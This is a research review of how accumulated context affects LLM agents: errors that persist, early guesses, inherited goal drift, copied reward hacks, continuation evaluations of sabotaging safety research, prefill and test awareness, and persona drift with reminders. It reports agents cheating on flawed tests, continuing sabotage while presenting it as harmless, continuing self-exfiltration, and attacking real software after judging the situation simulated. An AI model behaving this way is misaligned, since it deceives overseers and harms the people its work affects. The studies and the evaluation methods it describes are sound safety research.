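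An error can also persist without causing new ones if later steps build on it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model wrote a running count, added two numbers and reported whether the record's code had appeared before. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count by ten in one of the model's own answers, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and never corrected it, but it added 1 correctly at each later step and so made no new counting errors. Its reliance on the last value is understandable, since the task asked it to carry the count forward.

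All 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps when a line stating it preceded every later message. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, which disrupted the count in 15 of 20 runs, and then gave the true count once. Of those 15 runs, five never recovered, five recovered only temporarily, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, and one ended too soon to tell. Repeating the reminder before each message prevented counting errors in all 20 runs, but the reminder came from software that already had the correct count.

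Not all late errors come from earlier ones. Qwen3-8B misjudged whether a code had appeared before on about 0.2% of steps in the first half of the ledger and 1.1% in the second. The error rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier errors, although that left just five late errors on each of the two machines used.

### Guesses made too early

Users often explain what they want a little at a time, so a model may commit to an answer before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) reproduced this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long a boy needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The split version gives the melting rate last. A model that answers just before that piece will say three hours, and must then discard that answer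 to reach the correct one, five hours.

The researchers split 600 instructions into pieces, covering six tasks that included programming, database queries and summaries. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. Sending all the pieces in a single message gave 95% of the full-instruction score, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

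The models' consistency fell more than their ability. Across ten runs of each instruction, scores near the top of the range fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. Splitting an instruction into only two pieces was enough to cause the problem in the two models tested for this.

On the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations had an average score of 30.9 when the model first proposed a full solution in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. A conversation ended as soon as a solution was correct, so models that guessed early had more chances to succeed and still did worse. This is only a correlation, since some instructions may both invite an early guess and be harder to complete.

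Restating the instruction gives firmer evidence that the earlier conversation harms performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message and 76.6 when the user repeated them all at the end of a split conversation. The latest message contained the complete list both times, but in the second case the context also held the piecemeal conversation and the model's own attempts. By the end of a split conversation, proposed solutions on several tasks were also 20% to 300% longer than single-turn ones, which Laban and Hayashi attribute to assumptions that the model never removed.

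Later experiments deleted the models' replies and kept the user's messages. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), which split questions about videos, deleting the replies improved the accuracy of all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Wrong earlier replies also biased later answers. Part of the accuracy loss remained after the deletion, so the replies aren't the only cause.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on four of the tasks, with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode from 94.7% to 60.8%. Thinking therefore doesn't protect against early guesses as it did against slips in the running sum. One likely reason is that each turn of the sum specifies exactly what to do, whereas here the model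 has to detect that a casual remark has made its whole solution wrong.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame a misunderstanding between user and model. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess, and the model may take this as approval. They had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the main model answered, which raised average scores by 20 to 24 points. The gain supports their explanation, but it fits over-reliance on past answers just as well, because the main model received only the rewritten request and not its earlier guesses.

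They also argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because the user's intention remains ambiguous. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide evidence against this in *Found in Conversation*. They trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer a split instruction as they would answer the complete one. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

Deleting a model's replies makes later answers worse when a user refers back to them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations. About 36% of the follow-up messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation. Removing all the model's replies modestly lowered the quality of later answers, but replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text. In one example, a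 user who had received code for one method of analysing data asked for another method instead. The model carried over a setting from the old code that was wrong for the new method, but it wrote a correct program when the old code was removed from its context.

### Inheriting a goal from past actions

Goal drift is a departure of an agent's behaviour from the goal it was given, over the course of a run. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, asked whether an agent can acquire it from someone else's record. Their agents manage the investments of a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt sets the goal, which is either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and stocks that serve one goal work against the other. User messages contain market data, news and letters from stakeholders that press for the opposite goal. Drift at step t is

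GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

where B_goal is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, B_other is the money in stocks that fit the opposite one, and B_total is the whole budget. Drift is 0 if all the money follows the goal, 1 if it all goes against it, and 0.2 if the split is 80 to 20. The score depends on everything the fund owns and not only on the latest trade. An agent that takes over a drifting fund must therefore sell its predecessor's stocks to bring the score to 0.

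With no earlier history, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure, while GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, clearly drifted. The researchers then prefilled the newer models with the 30-step history of one GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. The table shows the results of this test and two others.

| Model | Takeover from GPT-4o-mini | System prompt rewritten after 15 steps | User message contradicts system prompt |
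|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | recovered consistently | adopted the new goal | followed the system prompt in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | continued the drift | adopted the new goal | usually followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | recognised the goal but recovered only partly | adopted the new goal | usually followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | continued some of the drift | kept the old goal | usually followed the user |
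| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | recognised the goal but recovered only partly | usually adopted the new goal | followed the system prompt more often than without thinking |
| Qwen3-235B | continued the drift | kept the old goal | followed the system prompt more than any model except the two GPTs |

After the takeover, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model generally made trades that increased the drift. Some of the other models may have failed more because they left earlier investments in place than because their goal had changed. In a variant, the system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then maximise profit, and GPT-4o-mini handed over control ten steps after that switch. Most newer models identified the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the environmental ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to 0 within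 ten steps.

Recovery also depended on the wording of the system prompt. GPT-5-mini recovered fully when the prompt explicitly required it to use the entire budget, including the stocks already held, but not when the researchers left out this requirement. An agent that keeps its stocks because it is unsure whether it may sell them will look as if it had inherited a goal.

The takeover results may also depend on the particular history, since all of them used the same GPT-4o-mini run. They depend on the task too. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the agent's job is to sort a hospital's emergency queue with insured patients first, while messages urge it to put the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue leaves fewer options than managing a portfolio, and so less ambiguity.

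The second test in the table most directly compares the influence of instructions with that of past actions. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the original system prompt to call for lower emissions before letting the same model continue for 10 steps. They counted the new goal as adopted if the average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8. Runs almost always followed one goal completely. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model kept pursuing profit.

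For these two models, 15 steps of past actions outweighed the text at the beginning of the context. Qwen3-235B mostly obeyed the system prompt when a user message openly contradicted it, so a general disregard for system prompts can't explain its behaviour. The Gemini models did the reverse. They changed course when the system prompt changed, but followed the user when the two conflicted. Sticking to the system prompt despite a conflicting user message is therefore a different ability from sticking to it despite conflicting past actions, and a developer who tests only one learns little about the other.

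The test was harder than an ordinary change of instructions. No message announced the change, so the agent seemed from the context to have ignored its prompt from the start, and after the edit the stakeholders argued for profit in their letters. Adding a new message, as Codex does when its permissions change, might work better, but the experiment didn't test this. It showed that silently rewriting the system prompt is an unreliable way to redirect an agent mid-run.

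### Cheating that spreads between agents

A record can also influence an agent that took no part in producing it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong value, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them running the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

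Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' code from the previous round, with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents with an accepted cheat in view, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those with only honest work in view.

Part of the cheating in teams came from a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When the file was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated if they received this sentence and 4 of 68 if they didn't. Adding a single accepted cheat had a separate effect, raising cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

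A teammate's cheat could influence other agents by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing them how to pass the faulty test, and there is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, even though the code was the same. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Rejecting a bad submission therefore gives limited protection if other agents can still read it.

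Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. This resembles the finding by Macar and colleagues that hand-written sentences have little effect on a model's reasoning. The cheat's apparent author mattered less than its actual author. All 84 agents copied a cheat attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

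The influence lasted into a new problem when the old conversation stayed in the context. When agents started the second problem with an empty file, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Passing on notes instead of the full transcript removed most of the difference, though notes that described the cheat approvingly might have preserved it.

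Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could read the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was 12%. In a separate team experiment, warnings were much less effective when the cheat was labelled "accepted". After a warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

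The size of these effects may be specific to problems like these, where no honest solution could pass all the tests. The effects also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where its context included a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test instead.

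## Whether models continue misconduct already under way

Some agents that took over a drifting fund or saw a teammate's cheating accepted continued in the same direction. Safety evaluators test for this with continuation evaluations, in which one model writes the start of a run where an agent misbehaves. The evaluators cut the run at some point, and the model under test must continue it as if the earlier steps were its own.

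Evaluators use this method because serious misconduct is rare. If a model sabotaged its work in one run out of 10,000, they would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. When they supply the start of the misconduct themselves, every run contains a case to study. But the test then measures how often a model continues misconduct, which may differ greatly from how often it would start it.

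*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an early result of this kind from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the developer's published report on the model's abilities and risks. Once the model believed it had begun copying itself out of its developer's control, it generally continued. Anthropic described this as "over-deference" to a user who was, in these cases, a past instance of the model.

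### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models as research assistants, and a model that secretly sabotaged safety research could make later models more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, builds tests for this risk. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the tested model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. The scenarios vary the research's goal and method, and whether the research changes or monitors the tested model itself or another model.

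UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, expanded the suite to 297 scenarios and added a continuation evaluation. A separate model generated realistic sabotage runs, including reasoning that showed the intent to sabotage, and the institute cut them off at various points. The institute checked whether the tested model exposed and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage. AI graders read the transcripts, with human review.

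The last column of the table covers only runs in which the supplied history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. It gives the share of those runs in which the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless.

| Model | Sabotage it began itself | Active continuation | Reasoning and output disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none | 7% | 65% |
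| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (pre-release version) | none | 0% | no cases |

The models differ much more in concealment than in continuation. If the 65% held for all of Mythos Preview's continuations, about 4.6% of its runs would include both sabotage and a misleading account of the work. The same calculation gives 0.2% to 0.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A supervisor who read only the final output would miss most of Mythos Preview's cases. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

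The absence of spontaneous sabotage is only partly reassuring. Graders flagged a few runs, which human reviewers attributed to grading errors. Even with no grading errors, zero cases in 297 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and that limit would apply only to situations like those tested. In the institute's technical report of the same name, Kirk, Souly and colleagues also found that every model sometimes completed only part of a task. Graders may find it hard to distinguish incomplete safety research from mild sabotage.

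UK AISI's summary gives one continuation rate per model, pooled over all the cut points, so it doesn't show whether a model abandons sabotage more readily near the start of a run than near the end. The self-conditioning experiments suggest that a longer record of misconduct could make continuation more likely, but it also gives the model more evidence that something is wrong.

### Stopping without reporting

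Wang and colleagues ran a similar evaluation on more models and always cut the transcripts late. They used 500 invented transcripts in which agents stole model weights, sabotaged research or gained access to data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they looked realistic, and they were revised until they passed. The researchers took the last quarter of the messages containing evidence of misconduct in each transcript, chose one at random, and cut the transcript just before it.

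The tested model then wrote one response. Claude Sonnet 4 graded whether the response continued the misconduct and, separately, whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. Release date predicted a model's result better than size did.

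Far fewer models acknowledged the earlier misconduct. Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in 38% and Sonnet 4.5 in 17%. Most models did so in fewer than 10%. A model can therefore score well on measures of continued misconduct by doing only the legitimate part of its task, without acknowledging what happened earlier.

This matters if the earlier actions have lasting effects. Suppose 1,000 sabotaged runs pass to a model that continues the sabotage in 7% of them and reports it in 48%. The model makes the damage worse in 70 runs and exposes it in 480. In the remaining 450, it stops the misconduct but leaves the existing damage in place, much as some agents in the hedge-fund experiment kept their predecessor's stocks. A single figure for whether the model continued the misconduct would not separate these 450 runs from the 480 it reported.

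One response also can't show how a whole run would end. If a model had a 6% chance of resuming the misconduct at each step, and the steps were independent, it would resume at some point in 46% of ten-step runs. But the steps aren't independent, because an honest step changes the context for the next one and may make further honest steps more likely. The 6% of responses in which GPT-5.2 continued misconduct also isn't comparable to Mythos Preview's 7%, which comes from different transcripts and a different task.

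### Recognising a planted history

A model may behave better after misconduct that it recognises as someone else's writing than after its own misconduct. Wang and colleagues call the ability to tell inserted text from the model's own "prefill awareness". They separate detection (identifying inserted text when asked) from resistance (moving from the inserted text's position back towards the model's usual behaviour).

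It is difficult to use misconduct to test whether a model notices text it didn't write, because the model may reject harmful text without noticing who wrote it. The researchers therefore began with harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. They wrote 1,527 questions and, for each of eight models, kept those that the model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text favouring one of the options in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or in a complete earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, and required an immediate answer.

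Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text that opposed its preference in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and it never mistook its own text for an insertion. When text was inserted in its reasoning, it returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases. Across all models, insertion points and directions of argument, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance to the inserted text was only 0.08.

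That figure compares averages, so it can hide a link between detection and resistance within one model. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted in nearly 70% of the cases it detected and just under 40% of those it missed, as calculated from the published percentages. But the model was asked about authorship after it had answered, so resistance may have caused some of the detection. A model that has argued for blockbusters and then chosen indie games can notice the contradiction. When Opus 4.5 explained why it suspected an invented earlier turn, it cited such a contradiction about half the time.

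Further experiments suggest that detection and resistance depend mainly on different cues. Rewriting the inserted text in another model's style multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detection by 4.7 but had little consistent effect on resistance. Making the text argue against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 and the odds of detection by only 1.7.

The difference between resistance and detection was even clearer on questions about ethics and power-seeking. Resistance to altered reasoning rose to 86.8%, while detection accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Opus 4.5 explicitly objected, it treated the inserted text as its own mistake or the question as a leading one, and almost never attributed the text to someone else. Models can evidently reject content because it is bad, which supports using continuation evaluations.

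### The 88% figure and its confounds

The misconduct transcripts seem to suggest the opposite. After each continuation, Wang and colleagues asked the model whether it had generated the earlier messages, and Opus 4.5 answered "not me" 88% of the time. If it recognised that the transcripts were planted, it might not behave as well when the earlier misconduct is its own.

The 88% has no control group, because the researchers had no examples of serious misconduct that Opus 4.5 had produced itself. Their usual measure, balanced accuracy, needs both kinds of history:

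balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("me" | own history) + P("not me" | foreign history)]

If Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of its own misconduct, its accuracy would be ½ × (12% + 88%), or 50%, no better than guessing. Its denials could then reflect little more than a judgment that it wouldn't behave that way.

Models can misidentify their own work even on ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues had models complete programming tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and then asked each model about its own and other models' runs. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all of them, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim a run if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process" behind a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made. A model that claims successes and disowns failures could easily disown misconduct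 too.

Formatting can also reveal that a history was planted. When Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes added tags to GPT-5.2's messages. The tested model received these tags, but Inspect didn't show them in the transcript. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text, and removing them shifted its answers about ordinary chats by 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to check the raw requests sent to a model.

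Asking about authorship draws attention to it. When the question didn't mention inserted text, accuracy on ordinary transcripts fell close to chance for almost every model. In another experiment, researchers replaced an assistant turn in conversations given to 14 models. Several could identify the replacements when asked. When the models were just told to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacements, and they rarely did.

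Kirk and colleagues measured prefill awareness in their own sabotage evaluation and found it low in all four Claude models. A simple worst case shows how much this matters. Let c be the observed continuation rate and d the share of histories that the model recognises as planted. If it never continues a history it recognises, its rate on the others is

c / (1 − d)

If the observed rate is 7%, the rate on unrecognised histories would be 7.8% if the model recognised 10% of the histories, and 58% if it recognised 88%. Mythos Preview's awareness was low, so its 7% probably needs little correction for this problem. An observed rate of 0% stays at 0% unless the model recognised every history, so recognising only some of them couldn't by itself explain Opus 4.7's result.

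Evaluators can also make planted text harder to recognise. When a model wrote the insertions after seeing five examples of its normal answers, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for planted reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the start of an answer, and from 9% to 0% for an earlier turn. Resistance fell less than detection. Researchers could use these harder-to-spot insertions to test how much a model's good results depend on recognising planted text.

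### Suspicion of a test

A model may suspect that it is being tested even if it accepts the history as its own. UK AISI found that all four Claude models, when asked, could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real usage data. Opus 4.7 also showed notably more unprompted awareness of being evaluated. Its perfect score is the hardest to interpret, because the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

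This problem persists in newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether the belief made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the other results for the belief's effect.

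In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In simulated repetitions of the case, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

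### What carries over to real runs

The same incident limits what we can conclude from the finding of no spontaneous sabotage. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards disabled, but nobody had planted the beginning of an attack. The two results don't contradict each other, because Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview and breaking into a network is unlike assisting with safety research. But they show that finding no misconduct in one kind of work doesn't rule it out in another.

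Evaluators can also start from a real run instead of an invented one. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic examined a transcript in which Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The company edited the transcript to make this evidence more obvious. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This kind of test avoids giving the model an invented history in a style unlike its own, but evaluators can run it only after a model has misbehaved.

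UK AISI acknowledges that it remains unclear whether models that continue misconduct are also more likely to begin it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 offers some evidence that one tendency can fall while the other rises. Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to prefills and harmful system prompts, so a developer who inferred one change from the other would have got its direction wrong.

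Invented histories can also bias the result in either direction. They may make a model look worse than it is by including misconduct it would never have begun. They may also make it look better, because they may influence it less than text from an actual run would. Vaid found that agents copied other agents' cheats far more often than cheats written by experimenters.

The continuation results apply most directly when one model takes over another's work, a case that UK AISI gives as a reason for running the test. In that case another model really did take the earlier steps, so a model that recognises this has understood its situation correctly, not seen through an experiment. It still needs to check the earlier work and report what it finds, and the low rates of acknowledgement suggest that many models don't.

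Telling the model that some of its history may come from elsewhere could help. On the harmless preference questions, a warning in the system prompt raised Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted text by 17 to 45 percentage points. But with complete earlier turns, the warning also made the model abandon its previous position more often when nothing had been tampered with (12% of cases, up from 1%). Wang and colleagues didn't test the warning on the misconduct transcripts, where the model would have to find and undo harmful actions as well as change its answer.

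## Drift over long sessions and the effect of reminders

In a session that lasts for hours, the original instructions may be a tiny fraction of the context. The rest is arguments, documents, code and tool results, some of which favour other behaviour. An early instruction can lose influence as this material builds up, or disappear when the software summarises the context. These problems need different remedies, because a model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

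### Opinions that change with the context

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models answered the same questions differently before and after a task. In one set of experiments, the task was a ten-round conversation with another model about moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after a debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its positions.

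In a second set of experiments, the models read political and historical works, up to 80,000 words at a time, without anyone trying to persuade them, and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, GPT-5 13.5% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%, generally in the political direction of the text. Models that did their own web research, which left mostly short excerpts and summaries in the context, changed between 1.7% and 10.8%.

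Geng and colleagues also had the models choose between actions that implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. In longer persuasion tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Asking a model for its opinion could therefore miss continuing changes in its behaviour.

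The highest figures probably overstate how unstable the models are in ordinary use. The researchers picked safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, so many of the cases may have been borderline. Changing an answer after a good argument is also not always a fault. The researchers tested the models immediately after each task, so the results don't show how long the changes last.

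Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for similar changes inside a model, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They gave it yes/no questions with both possible answers and trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal representations. If φ is the classifier's score for an answer, the margin for a set of questions is

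margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

A positive margin means the true answers score higher overall. The researchers then placed scripted conversations in the context, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it makes mystical claims about chakras. The margin for general science questions stayed positive, but the margin for questions on the conversation's own topic turned negative. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, only from 99% to 95% on general questions, but from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions.

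The classifier might have tracked what the model was expected to say instead of what was true. To reduce this risk, Lampinen and colleagues included training examples in which the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, but the margins still flipped.

The effect also appeared when the model hadn't written the conversation itself, but it was much weaker for science-fiction stories presented as fiction. When a script showed two copies of a model arguing about whether they were conscious, the margin swung with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-playing, which fits the swings better than a slow loss of the model's original beliefs. Either way, a classifier that monitors a model's internal activity can mislabel falsehoods in a long context if it was trained on short ones. The study covered only a few, rather extreme conversations, and the smallest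 Gemma model tested changed little.

### A model of drift that levels off

In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's predictions and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which has the original goal and the same conversation. The divergence Dₜ at turn t changes according to

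Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, ηₜ is random noise that averages zero, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. They approximate g with a straight line, a + bD. If a is positive and b is negative, a low divergence tends to rise and a high one tends to fall. At the equilibrium D*, the average change is zero. With reminders of average strength δ per turn, this gives

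a + bD* − δ = 0, so D* = (a − δ) / (−b)

Suppose a is 3 and b is −0.5. Without reminders, the equilibrium is 3/0.5 = 6. One reminder with a strength of 1 lowers the divergence to 5, but it then climbs back toward 6, reaching 5.5 and then 5.75 as the remaining gap halves each turn. A reminder on every turn lowers the equilibrium to (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4. A reminder on every fourth turn lowers the average divergence by a quarter as much, to 5.5.

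The researchers tested open models on two tasks. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone over eight turns, while later messages asked for a chattier style or a personal anecdote. In the other, models played customers of an airline or a shop over roughly ten turns. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and an AI judge's rating of how well the models kept to their roles and goals rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

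The table shows the fitted slopes and equilibria with and without reminders.

| Model | Slope b, without → with | Equilibrium D*, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 → −1.25 | 1.8 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | −1.05 → −1.01 | 14.8 → 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −1.43 → −2.44 | 20.4 → 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues report that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium, but it rose for the larger Llama model. For the smaller Llama model with reminders, the fitted line has no stable equilibrium. Each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b, which is −1.44 here, so the predicted swings keep growing.

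The negative slopes also can't show that drift has levelled off. If divergence were a constant plus independent noise, an unusually high value would tend to drop back on the next turn, which gives a slope of −1. Slow growth hardly changes this. For growth of s per turn and noise with variance σ², the expected slope is roughly

b ≈ −σ² / (σ² + s² Var(t))

where Var(t) is the variance of the turn numbers. Eight turns give seven changes to fit, for which Var(t) is 4. If divergence grew by 0.3 per turn with a noise standard deviation of 2, the slope would be about −0.92, yet over 100 turns the divergence would rise by 30. The data make very fast growth unlikely within these short conversations, but they can't distinguish a plateau from slow growth.

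### Persona drift in coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test because it uses much longer sessions. The researchers collected 57 real sessions with programming agents, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns. At various points, they copied the context and asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, so that the original session was unaffected. A model that might say it has no preferences in a new conversation might choose Python after a long session. A Claude model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. The researchers define persona drift as how far these scores fall below those for answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

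In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than with filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped by 0.83 points on average, while Claude Opus 4.1's did not drop. The drop usually came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score was already down 0.68 points after one step, and Sonnet 4.6's drop appeared between steps 5 and 25. Over all 57 sessions, the gap from filler was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first.

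This drift looks more like a response to the kind of text in the context than a gradual loss of the original persona, because shuffled text from the same session, or text from an unrelated one, had about the same effect. Most measurements used a fixed-length window, which limits how much drift could build up, but a test with full histories showed almost no change from start to end (+0.01, 95% interval −0.17 to +0.18). The evidence for a plateau is therefore stronger here than in the eight-turn experiment, although it concerns a different kind of drift.

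The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across all sessions was 0.17 points with the main judge but 0.04 with a combined score from five judges. The gap also varies widely among newer models, from 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 to almost nothing for GPT-6.

### Which reminders restored the persona

Ding and colleagues tested an "anchor", a reminder of about 78 tokens. The anchor states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then shows a bare one-line answer to a programming request. They compared it with exchanges that had the same structure but unrelated content, and with a "sandwich" that places the instructions both before the session and just before the question. The table gives average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions.

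| Inserted text | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.99 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Exchange about short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

Each of these short exchanges helped somewhat, perhaps because it interrupted the style of the session. The anchor's content added about 0.9 points over the unit-conversion exchange.

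A single anchor had a lasting effect. With Sonnet 4.5, answers to all five test questions still received the top score after 20 further turns, and with Sonnet 5 the score stayed near the maximum for about 100 assistant messages. Repeating the anchor every 30 messages made little difference because the first one had left almost no room for improvement. The anchor's text stays in the context and can affect every later answer, so the equilibrium model would not predict this persistence if it treated the anchor as a one-time push.

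Restating the session's original goal word for word did much worse. Its effect faded until scores were close to those with no reminder, even when it was repeated every 30 messages. This is probably because the goal described the coding task, while the questions tested whether the model would claim personal preferences. The anchor told the model directly how to answer such questions. The result shows that a reminder has to address the behaviour it is meant to change. The questions didn't test whether restating a goal keeps an agent working towards it.

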